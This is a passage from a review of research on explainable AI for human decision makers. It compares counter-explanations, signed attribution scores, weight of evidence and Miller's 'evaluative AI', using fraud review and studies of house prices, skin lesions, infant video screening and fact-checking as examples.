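This finding supports counter-explanations only if "negative" means an argument against the system's answer, but the word could also mean unfavourable information about whatever the user is judging. Neither "positive" nor "negative" describes a counter-explanation in Nunes and Jannach's own classification, where positive explanations cover why an option suits the user and negative ones cover why the user should relax a requirement.

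Research summarised by Hair and Bond (2018) found that people are more likely to notice unfavourable information than favourable information, give it more weight when they choose, and remember it more accurately. In a fraud alert, the unfavourable information is the evidence of fraud. A long customer history has a negative score because it counts against fraud, but it is good news about the customer. This bias could therefore lead a reviewer to give too little weight to the facts that might expose a false alarm.

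A reviewer may also discount opposing evidence because of its source. *Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists* (Commerford and Holman, 2022) cites an experiment in which auditors gave less weight to contradictory evidence when they believed it came from an AI system instead of a human specialist. That evidence did not contradict the AI's own recommendation, so a reviewer might react differently to a tool that presents evidence against its own answer.

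### Do these results apply to negative scores?

The closest evidence on negative attributions comes from the fourth group in the hotel-review experiment. These participants saw the words that LIME had identified as supporting or opposing the first model's prediction, marked in different colours. They accepted significantly more wrong predictions than people who saw a second model's disagreement (p = 0.009).

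The experiment does not show whether the opposing words helped, because Reingold and colleagues report no direct test between the fourth group and the people who saw only supporting words. Such a test would be nearly the same as the one proposed earlier for fraud analysts, but with hotel reviews and laypeople.

One model's signed scores might help less than a dissenting model because the words opposing the prediction were nearly always the weaker side. For 97% of the test reviews, the weights of the 15 most important words added up to the model's own prediction. Participants in the fourth group wrote that the colours made it easy to see how many words there were of each kind. Anyone who judged a review by comparing the two sides would usually agree with the model, whether it was right or wrong. A dissenting model can use evidence that the first model missed, and the weights of its words can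 add up to the opposite answer.

A worded argument can also include more than a score. In one of Srinivasan and Thomason's examples, the AI diagnoses acute laryngitis in a seven-year-old boy. The counter-explanation is that the pain is in one tonsil and under the jaw, which might suggest a more localised infection. This gives the reviewer a fact, an alternative and the connection between them, whereas a score of −0.9 next to "long customer history" gives only the fact and leaves the reviewer to work out the rest.

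The form of an explanation may matter as well as its content. Robbemond tested six forms of explanation with 375 people who judged whether statements were credible, and found that text and audio worked better than graphics. A sentence such as "This customer has been with us for ten years, which lowered the fraud score" might therefore help a bank more than a blue bar. But the study used a different task, and its explanations did not specifically argue against the AI's answer.

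Written objections have a disadvantage too, because a language model can produce a plausible one without any evidence. Srinivasan and Thomason instructed GPT-4o to give reasons against an answer even if it rated that answer as correct, and they warn that such explanations may contain invented details. A negative attribution at least identifies a feature that lowered the model's output. A tool that wrote its objections directly from the attribution scores would also identify such features.

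## Should a tool give evidence for and against each option instead of a recommendation?

A tool can withhold its recommendation and show evidence for and against every option instead. In an experiment on house prices, this cut people's agreement with a model's wrong predictions from 74% to 53%. Their agreement with its correct predictions also fell, from 82% to 76%. The design goes further than a counter-explanation, which gives evidence against an answer the user has already seen.

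### Testing the user's own hypothesis

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, uses the term "evaluative AI" for tools that give evidence for and against each option. He compares two friends who give advice: Bluster, who always states an answer and defends it, and Prudence, who asks what you are considering and gives you the evidence for and against it. Most explanation tools work like Bluster, and Miller wants more of them to work like Prudence. A fraud reviewer who suspected a stolen card would ask such a tool for the evidence for and against that hypothesis, and then perhaps for and against the hypothesis that the real customer is on holiday.

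Miller illustrates the idea with a mock-up for diagnosing skin lesions. The tool narrows seven diagnoses to three without ranking them. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, the tool shows her that the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support it, while its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. A contrastive explanation would give her only the evidence for the recommended diagnosis and against the others.

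Miller's reasons come from research on how people make decisions. The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues found that people first use intuition to narrow down the options, then look for evidence about each one in turn. Good decision makers look for evidence against an option as well as for it. Miller also draws on the philosopher Charles Peirce's account of abductive reasoning, in which a person notices something surprising, thinks of possible explanations and judges how plausible each one is. A fraud reviewer is trying to explain a surprising payment, and an explanation of the model's output gives her something else to explain.

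The most relevant study Miller cites is Rudolph's research on trainee anaesthetists (2003). Those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions quickly settled on a hypothesis and then looked for evidence against it. This supports showing people opposing evidence, but it doesn't show that a tool should withhold its answer. A recommendation could serve as the first hypothesis if the tool also showed the evidence against it.

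### Weight of evidence

To show evidence for and against a hypothesis, a tool needs a way to measure it. One measure is the weight of evidence, which the statistician I. J. Good developed and Alvarez-Melis, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2019), in *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations*, proposed for explaining models:

weight of e for h = log[ P(e | h) / P(e | not h) ]

Here h is the hypothesis and e is a finding. The weight is positive if the finding is more likely when the hypothesis is true, and negative if it is less likely. Adding the weight to the hypothesis's log-odds before the finding gives its log-odds after the finding.

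Suppose the customer has bought from the same merchant before, which is true of 10% of frauds and 40% of honest payments. The weight of this finding for fraud is log(0.1/0.4) = −1.39, whatever the probability of fraud was beforehand. If that probability was 0.5, the odds of fraud fall from 1 to 0.25, a probability of 0.2. If it was 0.9, the odds fall from 9 to 2.25, a probability of 0.69.

A negative SHAP value means only that a feature lowered the model's output compared with a baseline, whereas a negative weight of evidence means that the finding is rarer when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. The two are close for the payment at the customer's usual hour, which has a weight of evidence of −0.405 and a SHAP value of −0.324. They differ more for the busy shopping day, which scored −2 but has a weight of evidence of log(1) = 0.

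A reviewer can therefore trust the sign of a weight when she considers one finding at a time. Adding the weights of several findings still requires them to be independent within each class. If thieves who use a new device nearly always use a new delivery address too, adding both weights counts much of the same evidence twice. Adding weights can also miss evidence. The busy shopping day has a weight of zero, but it is informative in combination with the customer's spending.

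With three or more options, adding the weights can give the wrong total even if the findings are independent within each option. Suppose low, medium and high house prices are equally likely, and two features each occur in 10% of low-priced, 50% of medium-priced and 90% of high-priced houses. For "medium", each feature has a weight of log(0.5/0.5) = 0, so the total is zero. But both features occur in 25% of medium-priced houses and 41% of the others, so the correct weight for the pair is log(0.25/0.41) = −0.49.

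Two-sided lists of evidence are older than explainable AI. In 1984, Spiegelhalter and Knill-Jones introduced evidence balance sheets for gastroenterology, which listed the findings for and against a diagnosis, with a score for each finding. In *Making better decisions*, Seymour, Green and Vaz (1990) used the scoring system to predict breathing complications after surgery in elderly patients, and considered it suitable for many other medical settings.

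### An experiment with house prices

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, recruited 302 people online to judge whether houses in Ames, Iowa, had sold for a low, medium or high price. Each participant saw six facts about each of 12 houses, such as its age and location. The model was a naive Bayes classifier, which treats the features as independent within each price class, and it misclassified six of the 12 houses. Participants divided 100 points among the three price classes according to how likely they thought each was.

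One group saw the model's prediction and the weights of evidence for and against it. A second group saw the same weights but not the prediction, so they did not know which price the evidence was about. The third group saw the weights for all three prices, but not the prediction.

| | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence for the hidden prediction | Evidence for all three prices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
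| Agreed with wrong predictions | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Disagreed with right predictions | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Average time | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the likelihood a participant gave their answer and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The third group's score was significantly better (lower) than those of the other two. But both caution and accuracy can improve the score, and no group scored well. A participant who always gave their preferred answer a likelihood of 50% would have scored 0.25.

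The table also suggests that hiding the prediction reduced over-reliance by about 20 percentage points, whether people saw evidence about one price or all three. When the prediction was hidden, showing evidence for all three prices instead of one reduced under-reliance from 41% to 24%. So evidence on every option seems to have mainly helped people without a recommendation find the right answer.

None of the groups saw both a recommendation and the evidence for every option, so the results don't show whether the tool needs to withhold its recommendation. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) included a group that saw both, in an experiment in which 290 people judged whether a theme was present. It measured how well people could detect a theme separately from how readily they said one was present. The title suggests that performance was similar across the designs but that some of them biased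 people's answers.

The benefit in the house-price experiment also depended on how often the model was wrong. According to their formula for over-reliance, Le and colleagues counted any wrong answer about a house that the model had misjudged. On that reading, participants were right 61% of the time with evidence for all three prices and 54% with a recommendation. (They describe the measure in words as agreement with the model's wrong answer. In that case these percentages are upper limits, because a participant could reject one wrong price and choose another.)

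The model was wrong half of the time by design. If the effects stayed the same, a recommendation would lead to more right answers with any model wrong less than about 24% of the time. Many fraud alerts are false alarms, which favours withholding the recommendation. But an alert is itself a positive prediction, so a bank could hide the fraud score from a reviewer but not the model's conclusion. The retailer described earlier could withhold the recommendation more easily, because its analysts see payments that the model is unsure about.

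### When the evidence points to the wrong answer

In a second experiment, Le and colleagues asked 95 new participants to explain their answers. For ten of the 12 houses, people who saw evidence for all three prices used it more often than the other groups did. Some also noticed when two prices had about equally strong evidence, and then relied on their own knowledge or chose the price that seemed slightly more likely. This counts in favour of the design, since people could recognise a close decision without seeing a probability.

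For one house, however, all the evidence about "medium" supported it, and there was strong evidence against "high". All the participants chose "medium", but the correct answer was "high". Le and colleagues call this deceptive evidence. Showing both sides could not reveal the mistake, because the model's balance of evidence was itself wrong. A fraud reviewer would have the same problem with a false alarm whose evidence pointed almost entirely to fraud, unless she had information that the model lacked.

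### A tool for skin cancer

*Visual Evaluative AI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) presents a working version of Miller's skin-cancer example. The user uploads a magnified photograph of a lesion and selects one of seven diagnoses. The tool then finds visual features in the photograph and gives each a positive or negative weight of evidence for that diagnosis.

One version of the tool uses 12 features with medical names, such as "irregular streaks". The other finds its own features and labels them only with numbers, such as "Feature 3", so it shows five training images containing each feature to help the user work out what it represents. This version can reveal patterns that nobody has named.

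The researchers tested several versions on 140 images. The original model had an F1 score of 80.3% with the strongest of their three underlying networks. F1 combines how many cases a model finds with how many of its positive answers are right. With the same network, the tool scored 80.6% with unnamed features and 79.5% with named ones, so breaking the prediction down into a few pieces of evidence reduced accuracy little, if at all. The researchers take this as a sign that the evidence is accurate, but a model can make good predictions even if some of its individual weights are misleading. They left evaluation by doctors to future work.

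Doctors would also need to decide which evidence to ignore. In the house-price paper, Le and colleagues note that dense hair in a picture of a lesion might have a large weight although it is medically irrelevant. They suggest multiplying each weight by an importance score, which a doctor could set to zero.

### What clinicians wanted to see

A hospital study in Norway found that clinicians wanted to compare a model's evidence with their own judgement. For *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2026), Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues spent 18 months following the development of a system that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. Three clinicians tried it on nine infants and saw its estimate only after deciding on further treatment.

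The developers expected the clinicians to want technical explanations of the model, but when asked, the clinicians could not say what they needed. Then the system estimated an infant's risk at 1% although the clinicians were slightly worried, and one of them asked to see what in the video the estimate was based on. The developers made a graph of the estimated risk for each five-second stretch of video, so that the clinicians could replay the stretches with the highest risk.

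For the next infant, the graph highlighted the last 30 seconds of the video. The clinicians rewatched them and saw a clenched fist, which can be a sign of cerebral palsy but is usually a coincidence if there are no other signs. They could therefore discount the evidence themselves, as a fraud reviewer might discount a new device after talking to the customer.

The system later estimated a 76% risk for an infant the clinicians considered low-risk. One of them wondered what she had missed, so she watched the video again and carried out a further assessment. The infant did not do very well on it. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy but decided to monitor the child more closely. Sporsem and colleagues do not say whether the child turned out to have the condition, so it is unclear whether the estimate was a false positive.

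The clinicians didn't ask for evidence on both sides. Sporsem and colleagues interpret the graph as a form of evaluative AI because it let the clinicians test the prediction, but the system still gave its own answer. They also warn of an illusion of understanding. A clinician who recognises a clenched fist in a high-risk stretch may assume the model reacted to it, although the graph shows only when the risk rose, not why.

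### Source documents or explanations?

In a study of fact-checking, *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026), people used the underlying evidence more than the AI's explanations. The 208 participants saw eight claims, each with an AI system's verdict, its stated certainty and two source documents they could open on the same screen. Half of the verdicts were wrong, and participants decided whether to use each verdict or do more research.

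Participants said they used the documents in 67.8% of their decisions and the explanations in 51.8%. The second figure includes a control group whose "explanation" only repeated the verdict and the certainty; without that group, it was about 60%. Of all participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim. Earlier studies found that few people follow links to sources, so putting the evidence on the same screen probably helped.

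The study tested two-sided explanations, which resembled a list of positive and negative scores and described which passages in the documents made the system more certain of its verdict and which made it less certain. It also tested one-sided explanations, which gave only the reasons for the verdict. People used 32% of the wrong verdicts with two-sided explanations, 39% with one-sided ones and 36% with no real explanation. For right verdicts, the figures were 71%, 76% and 73%. The differences between the groups were not significant, and some participants found the two-sided explanations contradictory and confusing.

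This does not settle whether evidence on both sides helps, because everybody could read the documents. Warren and colleagues think this access made up for differences between the explanations. But the study had no group without documents, so we can't tell how much the documents reduced over-reliance. For a fraud reviewer, the equivalent would be the customer's account history, which may be more useful than a score that summarises it.

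### More work, and no answer

Miller accepts that evaluative AI will probably take more effort than following a recommendation. He cites an earlier experiment by Buçinca and others that tested designs that made people think before they saw the AI's answer. These designs reduced over-reliance slightly, but participants liked them least. The Norwegian clinicians also spent extra time replaying videos. In the house-price experiment, the groups did not differ significantly in the time they took, but with only three options and six facts, all the evidence could be read quickly.

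Miller also asks why people who ignore explanations would pay attention to evidence. He replies that they choose which hypothesis to examine, so the tool follows their reasoning instead of interrupting it. The fact-checking study offers some support, since most participants read the evidence when it was easy to reach.

Other users may want an answer. Miller reports that only three of more than 100 people at a talk preferred Bluster to Prudence, but they were choosing between two imaginary friends, not working through a queue of alerts. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of AI support in medical emergencies, more participants preferred information with a recommendation to no AI support (p = 0.049). This shows that participants liked having help, but not that they preferred a recommendation to information alone. Several also said that a recommendation they disagreed with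 had made them reconsider.

Miller limits his proposal to important, infrequent decisions that leave time to explore the options. Routine fraud review does not fit this description well, since the retailer's analysts took less than a minute to judge a payment when they saw only its details and score. A bank might still use evaluative AI for the difficult cases that analysts refer to a senior colleague. As a compromise, Miller also suggests that the user decide first and the tool intervene only if its assessment differs strongly from the user's.

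### False balance

Presenting evidence for and against each option can make a question look open when nearly all the evidence points one way. Suppose one finding has a weight of +4.0 for fraud and three others have weights of −0.2 each. A display that listed them in words would show one reason for suspicion and three against it, but the total is +3.4, which strongly suggests fraud.

The simplest remedy is to show the size of each weight and the total. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021), a later paper by Alvarez-Melis and others, sorts weights into seven grades, from "decisive against" to "decisive in favour", with "not significant" in the middle. A tool could shorten the list by leaving out the "not significant" evidence, as long as it still showed the sum of those weights.

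A list of the evidence for and against a rare event such as fraud should also show how common the event is, because the list is misleading without it. Suppose a new device adds 2.6 to the log-odds of fraud, a high amount adds 1.8 and an earlier purchase from the merchant subtracts 1.4. The total of +3.0 looks like a strong case for fraud. But if only one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, the log-odds start at −6.9 and end at −3.9, a probability of about 0.02.

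Listing the evidence for and against each option may draw more attention to a weak option than it deserves, even if the evidence is accurate. In the house-price experiment, people who saw evidence for every price disagreed with correct predictions about seven percentage points more often than people who saw a recommendation. This false balance could account for some of the difference, but the lack of a recommendation may explain it just as well.

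### Evidence about evidence

A list of weights cannot easily show that one fact undermines another piece of evidence. The position paper *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, August 2026) proposes using formal argumentation instead. The tool would draw a network in which each piece of evidence and each hypothesis is an argument that can support or attack others. In the earlier example of Alert A, "the customer has just bought a new phone" would attack "the new device suggests theft", which supports "fraud".

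Each argument starts with a weight between 0 and 1, and each connection also has a weight. A formula calculates the final strength of every argument from its starting weight and the strengths of the arguments that support or attack it. In the paper's example, symptoms support or attack three diagnoses, which support or attack three treatments. When every argument starts at 0.5 and every connection has a weight of 1, antiviral drugs and antibiotics both end at 0.40, and a bronchodilator, which opens the airways, ends at 0.31. A doctor who disagrees can change a weight or add an argument, and the tool recalculates the ranking.

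Yin and colleagues list principles for rankings, two of which are relevant to false balance. The "balance" principle requires supporting and opposing evidence of equal total strength to cancel out, however many items are on each side. The "dominance" principle requires that a hypothesis with stronger support not rank below another with equivalent evidence against it. Several existing formulas satisfy both principles, but it is unclear whether any of them also prevents small changes in the evidence from causing large changes in the ranking.

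The strengths are harder to check than weights of evidence. A bank can estimate how often a finding occurred in past fraudulent and honest payments, but a strength of 0.40 is not a probability and depends on starting weights that somebody has to choose. The proposal also assumes that the network is correct, and Yin and colleagues acknowledge that building a reliable one is still difficult.

A ranking could also make people fixate on the top option, which is the problem evaluative AI was supposed to solve. Miller warned in 2023 that showing the probability of each option might make people fixate on the most likely one, as a recommendation does. Yin and colleagues describe the ranking as the system's preference, not a final decision, but they have not tested whether users would treat it that way.
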